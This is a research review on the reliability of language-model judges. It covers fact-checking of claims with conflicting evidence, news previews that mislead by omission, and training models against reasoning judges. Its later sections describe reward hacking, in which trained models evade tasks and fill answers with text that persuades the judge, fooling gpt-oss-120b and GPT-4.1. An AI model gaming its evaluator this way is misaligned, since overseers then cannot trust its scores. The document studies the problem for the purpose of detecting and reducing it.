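Omissions in public claims and headlines often favour a conclusion, unlike those in the clinical notes. Two recent studies tested judges on such texts and gave them the omitted evidence. In one, the judge reads evidence for and against a claim and may answer that the evidence conflicts. In the other, it compares a news preview with the full article.

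### Claims with evidence on both sides

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators turned each fact-check into questions, answered them using web pages and chose one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last label covers claims on which sources disagree and technically true claims that mislead by leaving out important context. Only 6 to 8% of the claims have this label.

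Xu used these labels to test whether judges decline to take a side when the evidence is mixed. The test has 285 claims: 150 conflicting, 35 without enough evidence, and 100 clearly supported or refuted. Judges received the evidence the annotators had collected, so a bad search couldn't cause the judges to miss one side.

The prompt pushed judges towards "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for this answer, including a claim that is literally true but omits context. It told judges not to answer "refutes" just because the misleading side of a claim dominates. It also gave three worked examples, all with "conflicting" as the right answer.

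Xu first tested a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which decided by majority vote. On the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the panel read both the refutation for healthy people and the warning about patients with lung disease, and returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. It gave one-sided verdicts on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%). In nearly half of these cases, two judges outvoted a third that had not taken a side.

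Four newer models, each judging alone, gave one-sided verdicts on 21.3% to 48.0% of the conflicting claims. Xu also tried a short prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels, and a two-step version of the full prompt in which the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim. The table gives the share of conflicting claims that received a one-sided verdict, and the share of clear claims that the judge wrongly called conflicting:

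| Judge | One-sided verdicts: short prompt | Full prompt | Evidence listed first | False conflicts: short prompt | Full prompt | Evidence listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 18% | 0% | 9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 39% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 25% | 3% | 18% | 13% |

Xu says in one place that the short prompt produced fewer false conflicts and in another that the full prompt did. The table follows the first statement. If the second were correct, Mistral with the short prompt would have labelled 33% of clear claims as conflicting, and at most 41% of the claims that really were conflicting, so it would barely have distinguished the two.

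If the first reading is right, the full prompt made every judge more likely to answer "conflicting", whether or not the evidence was mixed. That lower threshold could explain much of the improvement. The judges also gave one-sided verdicts on 9% to 29% of the claims that lacked enough evidence, so their failure to withhold a verdict isn't limited to claims with conflicting evidence.

### Seeing the conflict and ruling anyway

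A judge might give a one-sided verdict because it overlooked the evidence on the other side. To check for this, Xu showed each judge the same claim and evidence again in a fresh conversation, with no mention of a verdict. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quoted passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When the two judges had correctly given a one-sided verdict on a clear claim, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing with the question. The test didn't work for the other two models, which recognised a conflict in little more than half of the claims they had themselves labelled conflicting.

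The fresh question drew attention to the two sides, so it shows that the judges could identify the conflict, but not that they had considered it before their first verdict. The two-step procedure gives more direct evidence. Even with its own list available, Terra gave one-sided verdicts on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them the list included evidence against the verdict. The same was true of 23 of Sonnet's 33 one-sided verdicts on such claims.

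Making judges list the evidence first reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models. For gpt-oss-120b, this had no measurable downside. For Terra, it prevented 17 one-sided verdicts but added 11 false conflicts.

That tradeoff would be much worse in practice, because over half of Xu's claims are conflicting, while few real claims are. Among 1,000 claims with the same mix as AVeriTeC's development set, 76 would be conflicting and 854 would be supported or refuted. At Terra's rates, listing the evidence first would prevent about 9 one-sided verdicts but add about 94 wrong "conflicting" verdicts.

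These results don't show what extended thinking would do. Xu disabled or minimised reasoning in the four individual judges. GPT-4o-mini is not a reasoning model, and Xu doesn't report whether the two Claude models on the panel used extended thinking. All the judges, however, wrote one to three sentences of reasoning before their verdicts.

The judges seem to have decided while writing those few sentences. In the 279 responses Xu measured, gpt-oss-120b assigned its verdict word a probability of at least 0.99998, so the explanation had almost entirely determined the verdict by the time the model reached it. A longer explanation would give the judge more room to weigh the other side before committing to a verdict, but the judge could also use that room to argue the other side away.

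### How reliable is the "conflicting" label?

The face-mask example is less clear than it looks. In Xu's fuller description, the warning is that long use of an N-95 mask could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. That is different from a shortage of oxygen, so a careful human fact-checker might also have answered "refuted".

AVeriTeC's annotators agreed reasonably well overall, with a chance-corrected score of 0.619. But that score comes from 100 claims annotated twice, of which only about seven would have been labelled conflicting. Schlichtkrull and colleagues don't report agreement for that label separately.

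Xu tried to check the labels and gave up after a trial round. Two reviewers read the same 20 claims under the same written rules and marked those where a judge should preserve the conflict instead of resolving it. One reviewer chose three and the other chose two, with no overlap. After discussing all five, they kept one. In a separate reading, one reviewer found nine of the 20 claims too vague to be true or false, often because they gave no date or used a word such as "unfair" without a standard.

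Because the labels are this uncertain, the 18.7% and 48.0% figures can't be read as rates of bad judgment. In some one-sided verdicts, the judge probably recognized both sides and reasonably found one much stronger. The recognition test can't rule this out, because it covered only whether both sides were present. The judges did ignore an explicit instruction not to resolve mixed evidence in favour of the dominant side, but they may still have weighed the evidence properly.

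The comparisons between prompts are more reliable because each judge evaluated the same claims with the same labels under every prompt. They show that how often a judge answers "conflicting" depends heavily on how the prompt defines the term.

### News previews that leave the wrong impression

The second study, *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models can recognise an accurate news preview that misleads by omission. A preview is a headline with its picture, which is all that many people see of a story on social media. One headline in the benchmark describes members of the Turkish military standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. Together with the picture, it suggests that soldiers are keeping order, but the article reports a failed military coup in which more than 265 people died.

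The researchers call a preview misleading if reading the article would substantially change a reader's view of what happened, what caused it, who was responsible or how serious it was. They consider a preview fair if the article only adds detail, because every headline leaves out most of its article.

To build the benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4.1 read only the preview and write down what a reader would conclude from it. The model then read the article, wrote down what the article supported, and compared the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same items independently, and the researchers kept only the items on which the two models agreed, about 84% of the total. The benchmark contains 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, with 1,000 set aside for testing. Three human annotators checked the test labels and agreed with about 94% of them.

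One annotator thought the Turkish preview was fair because the picture had already reminded them of the coup. Whether an omission misleads depends partly on what the reader already knows, and a judge has to guess that.

The models under test received the preview and the full article. Li and colleagues report recall for each class, which gives the detection rate on misleading previews and the false-alarm rate on fair ones:

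| Model | Misleading previews flagged | Fair previews flagged | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% | 1.6 |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 15% | 1.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 40% | 1.1 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates how well each model tells the two kinds of preview apart. Suppose a model gives each preview a hidden suspicion score and flags it if the score is high enough. If the scores for fair and misleading previews follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

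d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Changing the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning raises recall but also produces more false positives. It did both for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it added more false positives than the gain in recall required. With a d′ of 1.4, the ordinary model could have matched the thinking model's 71% recall by lowering its threshold, and would have wrongly flagged about 19% of fair previews. The thinking model wrongly flagged 32%. For the 235-billion-parameter model, reasoning didn't raise recall at all, while the false-positive rate rose from 4% to 19%. A lower threshold should have raised recall too, so the larger thinking model seems to have been worse at telling misleading previews from fair ones.

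Thinking therefore did not improve separation in either Qwen pair. The estimate for the smaller pair depends on the bell-curve assumption, but the larger pair's result is visible in the raw rates. Imperfect labels can't fully explain the larger pair's result. If annotators disagreed with 6% of the 1,000 labels, about 60 are doubtful, but the thinking version produced about 75 more false alarms than the ordinary one. However, Qwen's developers trained the ordinary and thinking versions separately, so differences in training may also have affected the results.

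Fox and colleagues found the opposite with clinical notes, where thinking made the same judge better at spotting the version with a missing fact. One likely reason is that the tasks call for different decisions. A clinical note should contain the penicillin allergy, so a judge that finds it missing has found a fault. Even a fair headline leaves out dozens of facts, and a judge that thinks for longer will find more of them. It then has to decide whether any of them would change a reader's mind. Li and colleagues observe that the reasoning models often treated minor, harmless differences as signs that a preview was misleading.

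### Comparing two impressions

Li and colleagues built their own detector, OMGuard, around that decision. It is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that writes what a reader would take from the preview, then what the article supports, and then judges whether the difference is large enough to mislead. During training, the researchers supplied both interpretations and trained the model only on the final verdict and the reason for it, because people can reasonably describe the same story in different ways.

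OMGuard flagged 88% of misleading previews and 16% of fair ones, a large improvement over the untrained model. To see what the two interpretations contributed, the researchers also trained a version on the labels alone, which flagged 75% of misleading previews and 7% of fair ones. They conclude that comparing the interpretations makes the model better at recognising subtle omissions. But both versions distinguish misleading previews from fair ones about equally well (d′ = 2.2), so most of OMGuard's extra detections could have come from a lower threshold for flagging.

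Another test suggests that writing out both impressions helps mainly when a model is too weak to form them accurately. When the researchers replaced each model's interpretations with GPT-4.1's, the untrained 8B model became 13 percentage points more accurate, while the larger models hardly changed. The larger models apparently understood both the preview and the article but had trouble deciding whether the difference mattered. The test probably overstates the benefit of the replacement, since GPT-4.1's interpretations also helped produce the labels.

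OMGuard's written reasons do have a practical use. The researchers asked models to rewrite misleading headlines by adding no more than three words. When free to change the style, the models succeeded about 86% of the time if they knew why the headline was misleading, but only 17% of the time if they knew just that it was misleading. An editor would presumably also find a reason such as "this leaves out the coup" more useful than a low score.

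### Recovering the missing context from other reports

A judge rarely has the complete article behind the text it reads. Two misinformation detection systems try to make up for this by looking at other news from the same days.

*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the first, OmiGraph, which finds similar news items from the days before a post appeared. A language model then suggests what the post left out and why, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". A trained classifier combines these suggestions with the post's text. On a set of English posts, this raised the macro-F1 of a simple text classifier (the average of its F1 scores for real news and misinformation) from 0.711 to 0.753.

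*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026) goes further by writing out the missing fact. Its system compares each sentence with three news reports from the previous week and uses a model to write a short phrase describing something in the report that the sentence leaves out. In one example, an article describes a violent crackdown on unarmed demonstrators. Other reports from the time add that only two officers were on duty and that the protesters had tried to storm government buildings.

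This system scored 0.786 on the English posts and 0.742 without the other reports. It scored 0.757 when the researchers kept the links to the reports but removed the phrases describing what was missing, so most of the benefit came from stating the missing fact.

OmiGraph's developers also had the language model guess what a post might have left out, without using other reports. This raised the simple classifier's score to 0.734. When they gave the model a list of common kinds of omission, the score rose to 0.742, a gain nearly three-quarters as large as the one from real reports. A judge might get some of the same benefit by thinking about what an answer leaves out before giving a verdict.

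The benchmark doesn't show that the guesses about omissions were right. Its labels mark only whether a post is misinformation, and many such posts contain plain falsehoods. Even a wrong guess could help the classifier by bringing in the model's general knowledge of the topic. Most of the English posts are also only one or two sentences long, so they leave out almost everything.

### Which failures thinking could repair

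A judge can fail on selected evidence because it lacks the omitted evidence, has that evidence but doesn't notice the omission, or notices the omission and gives the same verdict anyway. These failures need different remedies, but a wrong verdict alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, distinguished errors caused by missing evidence from errors caused by misusing evidence. They ran a fact-checker built on a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims, some from AVeriTeC. With small, easily searched collections of evidence, the system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of these claims. It declined to decide on 15 of them, and on the other 18 it reached a definite verdict that an automatic check rejected.

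These judges withheld verdicts they should have given, whereas Xu's judges made the opposite error. A general instruction to be more cautious or more decisive would reduce one error and worsen the other.

When the system had to search the full collections, including about twenty million passages from Wikipedia, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Pavlíček and colleagues also let the model decide what to search for next, in some versions by writing out questions and checking which ones it had answered. None of these versions recovered the lost accuracy.

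A judge can't recover a report it has never seen by thinking longer. Thinking might help it choose a better search or guess what is missing, as OmiGraph's model did. A sceptical judge can also discount a one-sided text without knowing what it leaves out, as in the example of a text that shows only three of ten studies. Neither Xu nor Li and colleagues tested this, because their judges could see the other side.

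Extended thinking has helped judges most with catching omissions, but only when the judge can tell what should be there, as in the clinical notes. Even with those notes, listing the facts and checking each one helped more. For news previews, a list of everything the headline leaves out would be nearly as long as the article, so the judge first needs a way to pick out the few facts that would change a reader's conclusion.

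When a judge notices a conflict but ignores it, it already has the information it needs, so more thinking could well help. But noticing a conflict and acting on it seem to be partly separate steps. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small Qwen model two documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of its responses. In one case, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the disagreement.

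Assefa and Cho then examined the model's internal activity. One pattern tracked which document the model would follow, and another, in a later layer, tracked whether it would mention the disagreement. For 109 responses in which the model had ignored the instruction, they artificially strengthened the patterns linked to disclosure, and the model then acknowledged the conflict in 46 of them. The model has only 0.8 billion parameters, so larger judges may work differently.

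A judge's verdict also doesn't always follow from its written reasoning. Pavlíček and colleagues tested the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found a sentence that contradicted the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. DeepSeek-R1 did something similar at greater length in the serfs example, where it overrode its own objection.

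A separate check that can block the verdict may work better than more thinking. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six models on tax problems, 108 of which contained contradictory information. When solving these problems, the four most accurate models stopped to point out the contradiction at most 15% of the time. When asked specifically to look for contradictions, the same models found 75% to 83% of them. When a problem had to pass this check before a model could answer it, all six models declined to answer 70% to 83% of the contradictory problems. The four most accurate models wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the sound problems. Solving each problem three times and declining when the answers differed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions.

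Xu's two-step procedure had no such condition. The judge listed the evidence on both sides and could then ignore the list. A rule could force it to answer "conflicting" whenever the list had entries on both sides, but this would mislabel the many clear claims that have a little evidence against them. Xu tested a stricter version in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the panel's judges, used a separate prompt to divide each claim into parts. The system then blocked one-sided verdicts when the evidence on an important part was mixed. This check flagged only 13 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, and also flagged 21 of the 100 clear claims. One of those clear claims was that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was known for a gruelling fitness regime. The evidence overwhelmingly supported this, but the check had found mixed evidence on a side issue.

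## Training a model against a reasoning judge

The tests described so far used fixed sets of answers. When a developer uses a judge's scores as training rewards, the answers change as the model trains. The model gradually learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

A weakness that looks harmless on a fixed test can ruin this kind of training. Suppose a judge gives top marks to one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1 in 1,000 answers in the test set. Getting all of these wrong lowers its accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if the model starts out writing such answers at the same rate, and each round of training doubles the odds, they will make up half of its answers after 10 rounds and 97% after 15, and the same judge will then be wrong about nearly every answer.

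A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a weak guide to its value as a source of rewards. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. What matters is which mistakes the judge makes and how easily a model stumbles on them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply two quantities to predict which flaw a model will exploit first:

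exposure = share of the model's answers with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

A flaw's exposure is the share of answers that contain it multiplied by how often the judge accepts those answers. A flaw that appears in 2% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 1.2%, while one that appears in 0.4% of answers and gets past 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.36%. In 12 runs where a small model exploited its judge, Lyu and colleagues found that the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In just six of those runs, it was also the flaw the judge accepted most often. They had to teach the model these flaws beforehand, because it almost never produced them on its own.

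Mathematics problems show the damage clearly because they have an answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school problems, using judges that gave verdicts without thinking. With a 3B judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 69% to 90%, while the model's accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. With a 7B judge, acceptance rose from 66% to 78% and accuracy stayed at 61%. Rewarding the same model for correct answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so the training method worked.

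### A gold standard and its imitators

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thinking makes a judge harder to exploit when there is no answer key. Its design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a "gold-standard" model in place of human raters.

The gold standard here was gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, at high effort. It scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. The non-thinking judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. The thinking judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through a round of GRPO,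 the algorithm used for J1, with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold-standard score)² / 81

so a judge that was three points off still earned 0.89. This second stage mostly taught the judges to stop producing badly formatted output.

The judges then supplied the rewards for training Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B for up to 1,200 steps. The researchers tracked scores from the training judge and the gold standard on 1,000 separate requests. They counted the training as a success if both scores rose, but considered the model to be hacking its judge if the judge's score rose while the gold standard's fell.

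### High scores for bad answers

Most models trained against non-thinking judges eventually earned a perfect 9 from the training judge, while their gold-standard scores rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and usually allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. Penalizing drift from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

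With the 4B and 8B thinking judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

The researchers read 100 answers from the Llama model trained with the 4B judge and found that, throughout, the model avoided the task and filled its answer with text meant to convince a judge that the answer was good. The judges' instructions already said to treat manipulative answers as very poor, and the researchers added further warnings, but these answers were still effective against gpt-oss-120b. In one published verdict, its reasoning repeats a false claim from the answer as fact, identifies nothing adversarial and ends with a score of 9.

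The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each model's answers, adjusted for length and formatting. One of the two trained models learned from a judge that scored single answers, and the other from a judge that compared pairs.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
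|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a comparing judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

A small model matched o3, a far stronger reasoning model, by deceiving the judge. The Qwen models trained the same way did worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the original models.

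For hard prompts, Arena-Hard has the judge write its own reference answer before comparing the candidates. In one verdict, the trained model's answer had misrepresented what the user wanted, and GPT-4.1 wrote its reference to fit that misrepresentation, so the reference agreed with the bad answer. J1's prompt also carries the risk that a candidate answer will influence the judge's reference.

### Two conditions on the benefit

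The gold-standard scores stayed up only when the judge had both learned from the gold standard's own reasoning and thought at enough length. The table compares judges by their agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, and by what happened to the models they trained.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no thinking | 87.8 | Collapsed |
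| 14B, no thinking, with the gold standard's scoring guides | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, thinking, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, thinking, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, imitating low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Showed severe hacking |
| 8B, imitating medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
| 4B, imitating high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | High |
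| 8B, imitating high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Agreement on the fixed test predicted these outcomes poorly. A non-thinking judge had the highest agreement, but the models trained against it collapsed. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning produced models with high scores.

The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of thinking per verdict. The experiment can't separate the benefit of thinking for longer from the benefit of copying the gold standard more fully, because the low-effort judge also had much less reasoning to imitate and about a quarter fewer training examples. Cutting short the high-effort judge's thinking during training would help to separate the two.

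### Weaknesses in common

Training a model against a judge favors answers that the judge overrates. This hacking is easy to see when the gold standard's scores fall, but it looks like progress if the gold standard overrates the same answers. Imitating the gold standard's reasoning seems to have removed many of the weaknesses that only the smaller judge had, but not those that both judges shared.

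This explains the results better than the idea that thinking makes a judge generally robust. The judges that learned to think through reinforcement learning alone also wrote out their reasoning, but models still exploited them. The original Qwen3-4B, used as a thinking judge with no extra training, did little better. It soon gave the models higher scores, but they showed only limited improvement by the gold standard.

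Thinking may still have been useful against the easier tricks. Models learned to fool the non-thinking judges early in training, but took hundreds of steps to find the trick that fooled the thinking judges. This harder-to-find trick was also more dangerous, because it worked on judges that weren't used in training.

### When the yardstick is also a model

One weakness of the study is that its gold standard is itself a language model, gpt-oss-120b. A high score can reflect a good answer or a mistake by gpt-oss-120b, and the scores alone don't show which. The only human check was the researchers' own reading of the 100 answers, which was enough to show that the Llama model's final scores were undeserved. But nobody rated answers from earlier in training, when the scores were rising slowly, so we don't know whether the thinking judges had produced a better model before it came to rely on the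 trick.

The choice of gold standard may decide which kind of judge appears to train better models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar comparison on creative writing, with the opposite ranking. Its thinking judges, trained by reinforcement learning without any reasoning to copy, were more accurate on the fixed test. But in seven of eight settings, models trained with the non-thinking judges reached higher ratings from the gold standard, which was also a non-thinking model. In both studies, the judges that worked best were those most like the gold standard.

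Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences could explain part of their result, and a small check with a different judge supports this. Going by the gold standard's ratings, the models trained by non-thinking judges should win about 69% and 82% of direct comparisons in two settings, but the other judge preferred them in 17 of 40 (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). The models' writing had also become formulaic. In one of the two settings, 94% of the winning model's sampled stories opened with the same line.

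Developers often defend training gains by showing that scores from other judges also rise, but this doesn't prove the gains are real. In *How2Everything* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained to write instructions gained 13 points with its training judge and 9 with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those gains may well be real, but the Llama models that deceived gpt-oss-120b would have passed the same kind of check with GPT-4.1.

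In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The rewards kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key. Rewarding correct answers directly took accuracy to 77.3%. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions for the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. They had to limit the length of the criticisms because the judge had been favouring long ones.

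Training against a judge doesn't always lead to hacking, at least in short runs. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the trained model's true accuracy for all 100 steps. But the Llama model took several hundred steps to learn its hack, so a 100-step run might have been too short to show one. Neither *Calibrated Decision Rewards* nor the experiment by Kenton and colleagues compared the same judge with thinking on and off.

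### Rewards for missing content

Training against a judge can also make omissions worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They tried GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b as judges and had three stronger models recheck the credit each judge gave.

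On medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of the new credit GPT-4o-mini gave early in training and 65% by the end. For gpt-oss-120b, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. A stronger judge helped a great deal, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In about 70% of the rejected cases, the judge had given credit for content that was missing or only partly there. It might accept one of two required points as enough, or infer a claim that the answer never made.

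Better checking didn't fix every problem, because about 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including material. After training with gpt-oss-120b, the completeness of the medical answers rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 points and conciseness by 2.91. When the three stronger models compared the answers without the criteria, they preferred the original model's answers on 78% of questions. Mahmoud and colleagues can't rule out errors that all the models share. Still, using a checklist's scores as rewards can lead a model to add more material, including false claims, even if the same checklist helps a judge find omissions in a fixed set of answers.
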